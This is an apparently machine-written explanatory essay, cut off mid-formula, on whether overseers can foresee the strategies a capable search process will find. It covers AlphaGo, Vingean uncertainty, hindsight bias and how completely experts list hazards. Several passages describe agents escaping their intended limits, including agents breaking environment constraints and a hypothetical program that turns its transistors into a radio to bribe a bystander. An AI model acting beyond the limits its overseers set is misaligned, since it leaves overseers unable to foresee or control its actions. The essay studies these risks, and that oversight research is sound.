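# Can overseers anticipate the strategies a capable search process will find?

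## Search processes, strategies and the people who approve them

A search process generates candidate strategies, scores them and keeps the better ones. Chess and Go engines work this way, as do evolutionary algorithms, which produce designs such as robot gaits, and AI agents that write, test and revise programs. A strategy is any course of action or design that could serve a given goal. Every search has an overseer, the person or body that sets the goal, states the limits and accepts or rejects what the search returns.

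When a program proposes a delivery schedule or a plan for cutting a factory's power bill, an overseer has to approve or reject it. A search is mostly worth running when the overseer could not have found as good a plan unaided, and the same gap in ability makes the plan hard to anticipate. Overseers who can anticipate the plan can set the right limits beforehand. Otherwise, they have to judge it on sight, refuse it or take it on trust. People have gathered a fair amount of evidence on how much overseers can anticipate, and a few terms make that evidence easier to understand.

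### How a search produces a strategy

A tree search looks ahead through moves, replies and replies to replies. It cannot examine every continuation in Go, which has about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, according to Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. Their program, DeepMind's AlphaGo, narrows the search with neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples. One network, the move-chooser, gives every legal move a probability. It learned from 30 million positions on an online Go server and picked the expert's actual move 57% of the time in positions it had not seen. Another network estimates who will win. AlphaGo then simulates many continuations, at each step following the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P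 is the move-chooser's probability and N is the number of earlier visits. At first the bonus favours moves that people would play, but it shrinks with every visit. After 2,999 visits, a move with a P of 0.3 has the same bonus as an untried move with a P of 0.0001. As the bonuses shrink, the average results count for more, so a search that starts from human habits can end on a move that hardly any human would choose.

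*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how an evolutionary algorithm works. The algorithm copies a data structure that encodes a design, changes some of its elements at random, and uses an automatic score, called a fitness function, to select which copies will breed. A legged robot might be scored on the distance it walks before it falls, without any part of the algorithm specifying how its legs should move. The robots that walk farthest become the parents of the next generation.

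In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and, over many trials, shifts towards the actions that brought more of it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that gets a positive reward for putting a mug in the sink and a negative one for breaking it. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks an action for each situation the agent might meet. An overseer who approves a policy therefore approves behaviour in situations that nobody has looked at yet.

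A language-model agent puts a text-generating model in a loop with a test. The model writes an attempt, often a piece of code, runs it, reads the score or error message and tries again. It draws on the huge amount of human writing it learned from rather than making random changes, so its first attempts tend to resemble what a competent person would try, though later ones may not. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, searches for more efficient algorithms in the space of computer programs. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, credits it with a novel way to multiply matrices, an operation on grids of numbers that nearly all modern neural networks rely on.

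AlphaGo's search and the language-model agent start close to what people do, while AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, started from completely random play. In all of these methods, the score determines which strategies survive, whether or not the overseer thought of them. The overseer influences the search only through the score, the limits and the final decision to approve or reject.

### The possible, the foreseen and the found

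We can distinguish three sets of strategies. The possible set contains every strategy that the rules, the physics or the simulator actually allows. The foreseen set contains the strategies, or kinds of strategy, that the overseers had in mind before the search ran. The found set contains the strategies that the search returned.

In an invented example, a dispatcher asks a program for the quickest order in which one van can visit four customers, A, B, C and D. Roadworks have shut the only road between A and C, so the van can't visit one directly after the other, which leaves 12 of the 24 possible orders. The dispatcher has three orders in mind: ABCD, DCBA and CABD. The program returns the two quickest, ABCD and BADC.

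ABCD is possible, foreseen and found, and the dispatcher approves it. DCBA is possible and the dispatcher foresaw it, but the search rejected it because it was slower. The dispatcher also foresaw CABD, having forgotten about the roadworks, but that order is impossible because it needs the closed road. BADC is the difficult case because it is possible and the search found it, but nobody foresaw it. Another nine orders are possible but neither foreseen nor found, so the dispatcher will never hear of them.

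Overseers can also make the reverse of the mistake about the roadworks, when they believe a strategy is impossible but the simulator allows it and the search returns it. Dharna and colleagues devote one class of their cases to agents that broke the intended constraints of their training environment and did what developers had thought impossible. So an overseer can count too many strategies as possible, or too few.

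The size of the foreseen set also depends on how coarse the description is. If the dispatcher had thought in kinds of route ("begin with A or B, the two nearest customers"), the set would have included BADC.

### Four things to anticipate

Whether the dispatcher saw the plan coming depends on what "the plan" means. It could be the exact action (BADC), the kind of strategy (begin nearby), the result (the van is back by noon) or what will not happen (the van never takes the closed road). People switch between these meanings without noticing, but being able to predict one does not guarantee being able to predict the others.

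Exact moves are hard to predict even when the player is human and data are plentiful. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) tests several models built to predict human chess moves, and the best is right 55.9% of the time. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) found that standard chess engines, though far stronger than the people whose moves they were predicting, did much less well than Maia, a model trained on human games. AlphaGo also predicted the wrong reply in an informal game against Fan Hui, the European champion, although in his commentary afterwards Fan Hui preferred the predicted move to the one he had played.

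Someone may predict an action correctly and still not know the result. When a chess piece has just been captured and only one recapture makes sense, a beginner can often name the next move exactly but have no idea who will win. A familiar kind of strategy can also produce an unfamiliar action. AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol was a shoulder hit, a type of move every serious player knows. But it was on the fifth line of the board, where, as David Silver of DeepMind recalls in Dharna and colleagues' collection, players learn never to put it. Even the people who built a system can fail to predict its results. Google wrote after the match that AlphaGo's four wins in five games had surprised everyone, including its own staff.

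An overseer who correctly predicts the result of a search may not notice that they are wrong about what will not happen. Dharna and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose reward rises as visible clutter falls. Its owner may correctly predict a clear floor but not foresee that the mugs will end up under the table, because the owner tacitly assumed that a clear floor would mean mugs in the cupboard.

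An overseer can sometimes establish an exclusion without understanding the plan at all. If the program rejects every order that puts A next to C, the dispatcher knows that the van won't take the road between them, whichever order it returns. But the exclusion has to hold for everything the search might return, so a single counterexample disproves it, and it is only as reliable as the check that enforces it.

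### Surprise and hindsight

Lehman and colleagues define surprise as observing an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, whether those came from intuition, past experience or a theoretical model. Surprise therefore depends on the experimenter, and the same gait can astonish one engineer and bore another. An algorithm can surprise even its own author, although it is a list of unambiguous instructions. Lehman and colleagues explain this with a well-known result in computer science that, for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them.

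In practice, people have often lost track of what they expected by the time anyone asks. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe the bias as an inability to recapture the uncertainty felt before an event, and they count more than 800 papers on it. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the original article on the classic 1975 experiment. Students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. Some read only the description. Others also read which outcome had "really" happened, and most of these groups read a false one. In all 24 comparisons, students who had been told an outcome gave it a higher probability than students who had read only the description, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The effect was stronger for outcomes that had looked unlikely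 beforehand. If that carries over to search, people will later underrate the difficulty of foreseeing a strategy most when it was hardest to foresee.

Fischhoff next asked students who had read an outcome to answer as they would have without it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who did not know the outcome. In a related study, people forecast events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the USSR and later tried to recall their forecasts. For events they believed had occurred, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had. Fischhoff suggests that people may reason from the outcome back to the start. He compares this to solving a maze backwards, which hides the places where one could have got lost on the way in.

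FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of the 1975 experiment and two failed ones. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found a gap of 0.60 standard deviations. The failures date from 2024 and 2025. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* covers a 1977 study of how people judge the results of scientific experiments, which is closer to an engineer's situation. The one recorded replication of that study succeeded, with 608 participants and a smaller gap of 0.40 standard deviations.

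Whether people can undo hindsight bias on request is less clear than Fischhoff suggested. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports an experiment in which participants who judged first in hindsight gave the actual outcome an average probability of 58.85%. When they then answered under foresight instructions, still knowing the outcome, the average fell to 49.22%, a drop about as large as the usual bias. The bias looks real, since many studies have found it, but people may be able to correct for it with deliberate effort.

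This affects how far we can trust reports of surprise. Lehman and colleagues consider experimenters well placed to report their own surprise, and ask readers who find a solution obvious in retrospect to allow for hindsight. The Nixon study suggests that experimenters would, if anything, remember being less surprised than they were. But a story retold around a laboratory for years may become exaggerated. An overseer can avoid both problems by writing down and dating the strategies they foresee before the search runs.

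### Surprise in bits

Where a large record of human choices exists, one can put a number on how unusual a strategy is. The surprisal of a strategy x is

surprisal(x) = −log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that a model of human choice gives to x. A strategy with a probability of one half carries 1 bit, one with a probability of a quarter carries 2, and every further halving adds another bit. Google put the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's move 37 at 1 in 10,000, which gives

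−log₂(1/10,000) = log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3 bits.

The move's surprisal was 13.3 bits, slightly more than that of 13 heads in a row from a fair coin. A random pick from 250 legal moves has a surprisal of about 8 bits, so the move was 40 times less likely than it would have been by chance. Human players were therefore avoiding it.

A move's surprisal depends on whose choices the model describes. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained nine versions of Maia, each on players within one narrow band of skill, and each version predicted best near its own band. A sacrifice that a weak club player would never consider may be routine for a master, so its surprisal is lower under a model of masters. Surprisal also depends on the quality of the model. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* reports that, on the same set of human moves, Maia was right 51.6% of the time and a newer model, Allie, was right 55.7%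 of the time, so the two must often give different probabilities to the same move. These scores count only how often a model's first guess was correct, so they give little help in judging whether moves that a model rates at 1 in 10,000 actually occur that often. Surprising strategies are among the moves with these very low probabilities.

The measured surprise also depends on how coarsely the move is described. Suppose that a position offers 20 moves of one general type, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Each move carries 13.3 bits of surprise, but the type as a whole has a probability of 1 in 500 and carries only 9. The figure for a single move therefore overstates the surprise for an overseer who was ready for the type.

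Surprisal doesn't measure quality. Google also gave odds of 1 in 10,000 for Lee Sedol's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win, but many moves are just as rare because they are terrible. Surprisal doesn't measure danger either. The order BADC might surprise the dispatcher and harm nobody, while the order everyone expected could take the van past a school at closing time.

Most overseers could not compute the number anyway, because they have too few past decisions to compare against. Chess and Go have millions of recorded human decisions in comparable positions, but a plan to reroute a city's drains has perhaps a dozen precedents, so the foreseen set is whatever the engineers happened to think of.

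## Predicting the result without predicting the moves

The drainage engineers would do better with thousands of precedents than with a dozen. But a record of human choices mainly helps to predict humans, and the engineers' plan may come from a search that plans better than any of them. In that case they could not predict the plan exactly, whatever records they had, according to an argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, made in a series of blog posts in 2008. Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, sets out the argument at more length. The more hopeful half of the argument is that the engineers may still be able to predict what the plan will achieve.

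### A better player's moves

The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* argues roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who could predict every move of a better player could play as well as that player, by making the predicted moves.
2. We do not play as well as that player.
3. So we cannot predict every move.

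The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must dispute a premise. One consequence is that by making Deep Blue better at chess than they were, its programmers gave up the ability to foresee its moves, though they still knew it would try to win.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is better than some ordinary grandmaster if one can't predict the moves of either. A weak player can only guess that the next move will be the best one they can see, so they make the same guess whichever of the two is playing. Their belief that Kasparov is better affects only their prediction of who will win. In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will reach the airport.

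Arbital calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty. As a program becomes more capable, we become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their final outcome. The name comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who proposed a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell turned it down: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

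### What a surprising move tells an opponent

Someone can predict how a game will end without predicting the moves that lead there. Arbital explains this with a thought experiment. Suppose that a player gives a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves on every turn. Even a player who knows nothing can be well calibrated by giving each of 20 legal moves a probability of 5%, because Deep Blue will play exactly one of them. Now suppose the player faces RandomBlue instead, a program that draws each move at random from those probabilities. On any single turn, the player gives the same probabilities to both programs' moves, but expects to do much better against RandomBlue over a whole game.

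The difference matters when a move surprises the player. Suppose the player thinks that three possible moves would give the program a 60%, a 55% and a 30% chance of winning, and the program plays the third. If the program is RandomBlue, it chose the move at random, so 30% is still the best estimate. If it is Deep Blue, its search rated the move above the other two, and if the player trusts that search more than their own judgement, the chance of winning is probably well above 30%. The search might have preferred the third move only because the first two were worse than the player thought, but the third also had to beat every other legal move, so the player more likely underrated it.

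The same reasoning applies to an overseer who receives a surprising plan. If the search has a good record, the surprise is some evidence that it found something the overseer missed, but if the search is broken or barely tested, the plan may be no better than one of RandomBlue's blunders. Even when the search has a good record, the overseer has learned only that the plan scores well, and the score may not capture what they wanted.

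### Approving a successor

According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in domains too complicated for perfect play. Vinge's principle is that the agent therefore has to approve a more capable successor without knowing the successor's exact actions, and the same applies to an overseer approving a capable system.

Such an approval requires Vingean reflection, which is reasoning about a thinking system, possibly one's own future self, whose exact outputs one can't predict. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of a chess player that models itself and is deciding whether to think for another minute. It wouldn't do so if it expected the extra thinking to be aimed at losing, but it can't know in advance what those thoughts will be.

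Tiling agents theory, a mathematical study of agents that build successors, makes this a rule about what an approval may refer to. The successor's actions can appear only inside quantifiers, in statements about all of its actions or about the existence of some action. An agent might approve its successor because it has proved that

for every action b, if the successor takes b, then b serves the goal.

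A prediction of the result can't rely on a premise such as "the successor will take action number 17". The delivery dispatcher's assurance about the closed road met this requirement because it covered every order the program might return.

### From noughts and crosses to a real chessboard

How much an overseer can predict depends on the domain as well as on the gap in ability. In noughts and crosses, two players can fill the nine squares in at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders, and so many of these are equivalent that an ordinary person can learn perfect play. Even a perfect opponent can only draw against that person. Extra intelligence gives no advantage in this game, and the second premise of Yudkowsky's argument fails because we do play as well as the best possible player.

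Nobody can search chess in this way, so a better player can keep surprising a worse one. The rules still set hard limits on the surprises. A bishop that starts on a white square never reaches a black one, and nobody gets three moves in a row.

Those limits no longer apply if "chess" means two people at a table, one of whom will do anything to win. That player can bribe the opponent, drug them, switch the pieces while they look away, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. Nobody could list every such strategy, and we can't work out where the possibilities end from what we know about rooms and people.

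A domain is rich if it is too large and irregular for us to search for its best strategies, or if we can't tell from its known rules what is impossible. *Rich domain*, the reference entry for the term, requires both conditions, so it counts chess at a real table as rich but not chess confined to the board. The looser definition is more useful to an overseer because Vinge's principle already applies on the board. Under either definition, even noughts and crosses can become rich once a physical machine plays it, because the machine may be able to affect things outside the game. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the far-fetched example of a program that turns its own transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

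An agent is cognitively uncontainable when people could not think of every strategy it might use. Its search may then find strategies that overseers would not have foreseen however long they tried. In a stronger form of uncontainability, the agent may find strategies that overseers would not recognise as good even if they saw them beforehand.

### How often people match an engine

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) turns Yudkowsky's argument into a proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. That person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition. The proof rules out "precise and consistent" prediction, but Yampolskiy grants that people may still do better than chance, and how much better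 matters a lot to an overseer.

Chess gives a rough estimate of how often human players, and models trained to predict them, choose the same move as a strong engine. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, who built the Maia models to predict human moves, tested engines on about 500,000 positions from online games for each rating band. Stockfish, then the computer world champion, searched to a depth of 15 and chose the same move as players rated around 1900 in 41.1% of positions. For players rated around 1100, the figure was about five points lower. The Maia models agreed with Stockfish at that depth in 42% to 46% of positions, and with the strongest version of Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, in 57% to 63%. A position typically has 20 or more legal moves, so a random guess would match about 5% of the time at most.

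These figures measure prediction only indirectly, because the players were choosing their own moves, often quickly, and had not been asked to guess the engine's. They were also amateurs. *Game Intelligence* (2023) compares over a million moves from elite tournaments with an engine's choices, using a score that is lower when the moves are closer to the engine's best. Magnus Carlsen scores 0.66, Kasparov 0.71 and Bobby Fischer 0.75. But someone can play superbly without choosing the engine's move. Fischer shares first place with the other two in the paper's overall ranking, apparently because his moves led his opponents into more mistakes.

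An overseer who often predicts single moves correctly is still much less likely to predict a whole long plan. If they guessed each step correctly 45% of the time, and the steps were independent, they would get ten in a row right about once in 3,000 attempts. Even at 99% per step, they would make at least one mistake in about a third of 40-step plans. It therefore seems safe to conclude that we can't predict every move, although people may predict a good share of them.

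Overseers will probably predict the easiest strategies. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and chess master who has compared human moves with engine moves, states in *Chess Research and Public Interests* (2026) that strong players are likelier to find the best move when it is much better than the alternatives. By the same principle, overseers' predictions are likely to match the search process's choices least often when several options look plausible, which is when overseers need the most help.

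However, an overseer who names a different but equally good move has failed to predict the engine's plan but may still understand the position well. Regan notes that some positions have several equally good moves, and that engines change their preferred move as they search deeper. In McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's tests, Stockfish at depth 15 agreed with Stockfish at depth 11 on only 69% of moves, and with the strongest Leela on 47%. ChessBase, a chess software company, therefore compares a player's moves with the choices of several engines. In its invented example, five moves out of ten match Stockfish, but seven match at least one leading engine.

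Programs that learn to predict a strong player tend to play well, which supports the first premise. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained a neural network on games Leela played against itself to predict the moves that Leela's search favoured. The network then played whichever move it rated most likely, without looking ahead. It solved 93.5% of 10,000 chess puzzles and beat earlier programs that also played without search. But the researchers point out that no predictor could match Leela's moves anywhere near 100% of the time, partly because Leela's self-play includes some randomness. A program can therefore fail to predict a move for reasons other than inferior skill.

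Human moves are hard to predict for reasons like these. Maia-3, from Monroe and colleagues, reached 57.1% accuracy on a standard test set, where the previous best was 55.9%. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) reports a model that also uses the players' clocks. On a different set of games, it beats Maia-3 by 1.34 percentage points overall and by 4.92 points when players are nearly out of time. Looking ahead for good moves made the original Maia 5 to 10 points worse at predicting people. Knowing how tired or hurried a weaker player is helps more in predicting their moves than playing better chess does.

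### Familiar plans and strange searches

The argument is also compatible with predicting the kind of strategy. A spectator at a grandmaster's game may see that an attack on the king is coming. Suppose there are 30 legal moves, all equally likely as far as the spectator knows, and six of them would further the attack. Knowing that the next move will be one of those six removes log₂(30/6) ≈ 2.3 of the log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits of uncertainty. The spectator still couldn't play like a grandmaster, because they wouldn't know which of the six to choose. Yudkowsky's first premise therefore doesn't apply, since it requires a prediction exact enough to copy.

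Arbital suggests that we might recognise some strategies without knowing the goal. If we found an alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables, we could guess that it moved fluids and electricity efficiently, whatever it was for. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that the same means are useful for many ends. Yampolskiy collects some bolder predictions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Michael Nielsen, replying to Vinge, proposed using the laws of physics to exclude some futures. Nobody has been able to test predictions about superintelligence, so they are weaker evidence than the chess data. But they are consistent with Vinge's principle, because they only predict the kind of thing that will happen or rule some things out.

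A search can also be hard to predict without being clever. Arbital notes that a program might be less competent than a human overall and still surprise people, because it searches parts of a rich domain that humans have trouble searching. Early versions of Leela played almost at random, and the weakest one tested chose the same move as the Maia model of 1900-rated players only 28% of the time.

Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system. The chess data don't fit this well. As Leela became stronger, its best match rate with human players rose from 26% to 46%. Stockfish's best rate fell from 39.1% at depth 1 to 35.4% at depth 5, then rose to 41.1% at depth 15. The strongest version of each engine matched human moves most often, perhaps because good players of every kind find the same move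 when one move is clearly best. This doesn't refute Vingean uncertainty, since 46% is far from predicting every move. But an overseer's failure to understand a plan isn't a reliable sign that the planner is highly intelligent.

### Reading the program does not always help

A reader of Arbital's page on Vinge's principle correctly objects that anyone, including an overseer, could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its code on paper, since it only followed instructions. That person would be running Deep Blue by hand and so would play as well as Deep Blue, as the first premise requires. This would take an absurd amount of time, so Arbital's version of the claim is about prediction without machine aid.

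People can sometimes predict the result of a process without following every step. Yudkowsky describes a coin that starts heads up and turns over once a minute. After 100 minutes it shows heads, because 100 is even. No such shortcut works for every program. Suppose a procedure could examine any program and correctly determine whether it would ever print the word "yes". A programmer could then write a program that applied the procedure to its own code and did the opposite of the prediction, so no such procedure can exist. Rice's theorem extends this to every question about what programs do, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

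The theorem rules out only a single method that works for all programs, and people routinely prove things about particular programs. It applies to unintelligent programs as much as to intelligent ones, so it can't explain why a more capable system would be harder to predict. And a chess engine with a time limit always produces a move, so anyone with a copy can run it to see which move it picks.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility is closer to the overseer's problem, because it concerns processes whose detailed behaviour nobody can predict without running them. But Israeli and Goldenfeld, whom Yampolskiy cites, found that some irreducible processes become predictable when one stops tracking the small-scale details. They studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules.

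Running a copy first is a sensible precaution, and it may be enough for a fixed plan in a good simulator. It works less well for a system that will keep choosing actions as circumstances change, because the trial shows only what the system does in the circumstances the testers thought to include.

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible. That seems too strong, since an enforced exclusion can block actions nobody foresaw. His pessimism is more persuasive in domains where nobody knows how to write the exclusions down.

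### When the result is predictable

The hopeful half of the argument has its own premises. Yudkowsky says that before he gets into his friend's car, he needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, is a good enough planner and knows the city. If the friend secretly wanted him to miss it, better driving skills would make that easier.

Chess makes the first requirement look trivial because the rules define winning and the programmers write that goal into the engine. Elsewhere, it is a research problem. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists as one of its main challenges how to create an agent that "will reliably pursue the goals it is given". Let g be the probability that a system pursues the goal the overseer has in mind, c its chance of success if it does, and r the chance that the desired result comes about anyway if it pursues something else. Then

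P(result) = g·c + (1 − g)·r.

With g = 0.9 and r = 0.1, raising c from 0.6 to 0.99 increases the overseer's confidence in the result from 55% to about 90%. Further gains in competence cannot raise it above 91%, because the remaining doubt is about the goal. A more competent system may also have a lower r, since it will be better at achieving its own goal if that goal conflicts with the overseer's.

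Predicting a result also requires evidence that the search is competent. One reader of Yudkowsky's post argues that predictable results from unpredictable actions are not mysterious, since any thermostat produces them. Someone who sets it to 20°C can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and the number of guests. The reader says much the same of Kasparov, whose record shows that he can beat ordinary masters. AlphaGo at first had no comparable record against top players, and even its own makers were surprised when it won. An overseer who receives the first plan from a new search has very little evidence that the search is competent.

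An overseer can forecast the result correctly and still miss most of what they care about. "Kasparov wins" is consistent with a vast number of final positions, and in chess nobody minds which of them occurs. But the passenger on the way to the airport cares a great deal whether the friend driving jumps red lights or hits a cyclist, and that depends on how the friend drives, which the passenger could not predict.

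Yampolskiy claims that the great majority of paths to any desirable state are unsafe, most of them because of side effects. He gives no count, and it's hard to see how anyone could produce one. But a search compares paths by their score, so a harm the score leaves out will not make it prefer another path. The passenger can ask the friend not to run red lights or drive on the pavement. If the friend agrees, the forecast becomes more useful, but it still covers only the harms the passenger thought to mention.

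## How completely experts list the possibilities

The passenger on the way to the airport thought of red lights and the pavement. To test how many other harms a careful person would name, researchers can ask for a list in advance and compare it with a fuller one. Most of the evidence comes from safety engineering and computer security, where people write such lists for a living. They list things that could go wrong rather than strategies, but like overseers, they have to write down possibilities before anyone knows which ones will matter.

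### The car that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they first published in 1978. They showed college students a fault tree for a car that won't start and asked them to divide 100 delayed trips among the causes. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Ninety-three students saw the full tree, and two smaller groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. The researchers warned all the students that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

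Cars can still fail in ways that have been deleted from a tree diagram, so students should count those failures under "other". Students who saw the full tree attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to other problems. Students whose tree lacked the first three should therefore have attributed about 46.8% to "other", but they attributed 14.0%.

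| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the shortened tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 car mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years' experience, and the comparison figures in their row come from 13 mechanics who saw the full tree. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, which seems a little harsh. On the same shortened tree, the mechanics made 41% of the increase they should have made and the students only 16%, though both percentages are imprecise because the groups were small. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a similar pattern, in which people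 who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

The "correct" figures come from other people's estimates rather than from breakdown records. The students may also have reasonably assumed that the diagram included the main causes. An overseer reading someone else's list of risks is tempted to make the same assumption. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged it less likely that a car would fail to start, so a short list of risks can make an undertaking look safer.

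### Lists measured against longer lists

People who fail to notice gaps in someone else's list might still write a good one themselves. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, measured how well people do this in threat modelling, which means listing the ways an attacker could misuse a piece of software, usually from its design. The 57 participants, final-year master's students working mostly in teams of four, analysed an online publishing system for newspapers. They used STRIDE, a Microsoft method that supplies checklists for six kinds of threat, such as impersonating a user or making a service unavailable.

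In the first two years of the study, ten teams spent an average of 25 hours each on the task. They found 21.1 valid threats on average and missed 38.7. Their average recall, the share of the reference list that a team found, was 0.36. In the third year, four more teams analysed a version of the system that already had some security controls, and their recall was 0.31.

The researchers built the reference list from the same checklists the students were using, so the students missed threats that were printed in front of them. The researchers decided which entries applied to the system and counted the ones each team left out. They had the impression that the number of entries overwhelmed the teams. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not reliably find more. The students also seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

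Professionals might do better, although these students had more training in threat modelling than was standard at Microsoft. Recall against every real threat could also be lower than 0.36, because the reference list was limited to the catalogue. A team that thought of a real attack outside the catalogue got no credit, since a valid threat had to match a checklist entry.

Accident records avoid this problem because accidents happen whether or not anyone has thought of them. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a data bank. They judged that four standard methods would have identified 55% of the contributing factors overall, including 66% of those involving physical equipment, 49% of those involving human actions and 33% of those involving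 management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnoses of the state of the process were the hardest to identify. Incident records leave out hazards that have not yet caused an incident. Suokas and Pyy also knew what had gone wrong when they made their judgments, so hindsight bias may have made the 55% figure too high.

One of the four methods was HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, in which a team goes through a plant section by section and brainstorms causes for deviations such as high pressure. MacGregor's *Results Matter* compares real HAZOP reviews of three oil and gas facilities with a second method, in which an analyst follows the flow through the plant and imagines each component failing in turn. The HAZOP reviews listed 822 causes of trouble and the second method listed 1,682. At the largest facility, though, 95 causes appeared only in the HAZOP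 review, while 1,024 appeared only in the second analysis.

The totals are somewhat suspect because MacGregor promotes the second method, and because a list can grow when its writer divides causes more finely. But these reasons don't easily explain some of the omissions. In two of the three HAZOP reviews, the team never considered a fire. At one facility, the HAZOP team found almost as many causes as were found with the second method in the first section (23 versus 24) but far fewer in the last (2 versus 10), perhaps because people were tired or running out of time.

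The reviewers also considered the failure of individual pumps and valves and assumed that this covered a power cut, which can stop many of them at once. Ten components have 10 possible single failures but 2¹⁰ − 10 − 1 = 1,013 possible combinations of two or more failures. Nobody lists all of those, so people have to notice the shared causes that make some combinations likely. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together. An automated search doesn't have to identify shared causes if it can try combinations and keep the ones that score well.

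None of these reference lists is complete. Suokas's 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, therefore used several, drawn from independent analyses of the same object, the results of other methods, and actual accidents. Suokas attributes many of the omissions to analysts searching more by rules of thumb than by an exhaustive procedure. In 2017, *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, by Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, still called hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment.

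Recall was about a third in the student study and a little over half in the Finnish study. I would not apply either number to a new domain, but it seems safe to assume that an overseer's first list will leave out a large share of what a more patient person could list.

### Improbable, or not in mind

An overseer can leave a strategy off the list because it seems too unlikely, or because it never came to mind. Economists call the second case unawareness. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper, 2013) describes it as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information, and shows how the difference could appear in people's choices.

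Suppose that one of the delivery customers has a yard with a gate. Dispatcher A has considered whether the gate might be locked and gives this a probability of zero. Dispatcher B has never thought about the gate. An insurance policy contains a clause that pays £10 if the gate is locked, which doesn't make the policy worth more to either dispatcher. If the clause instead pays £10 when the gate is *not* locked, A regards this as a certain £10. B still values the policy the same, because B's picture of the delivery doesn't include a gate. In Schipper's terms, an event is null for someone if what happens to them in that event makes no difference to their choices. The locked gate is null for both dispatchers, but its negation is null only for B.

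This test is awkward to run in practice, because asking B about the gate makes B aware of it.

The two dispatchers also have to revise their beliefs differently. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, multiplies the earlier probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so A's zero stays at zero whatever A observes. B has no earlier probability to multiply. Suppose B thinks that a late van is due to traffic 60% of the time and to a breakdown 40% of the time. A colleague then mentions the gate, and B decides that it would explain a quarter of late arrivals. Economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases, called reverse Bayesianism, which *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states as

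π₁(E) / π₁(F) = π₀(E) / π₀(F),

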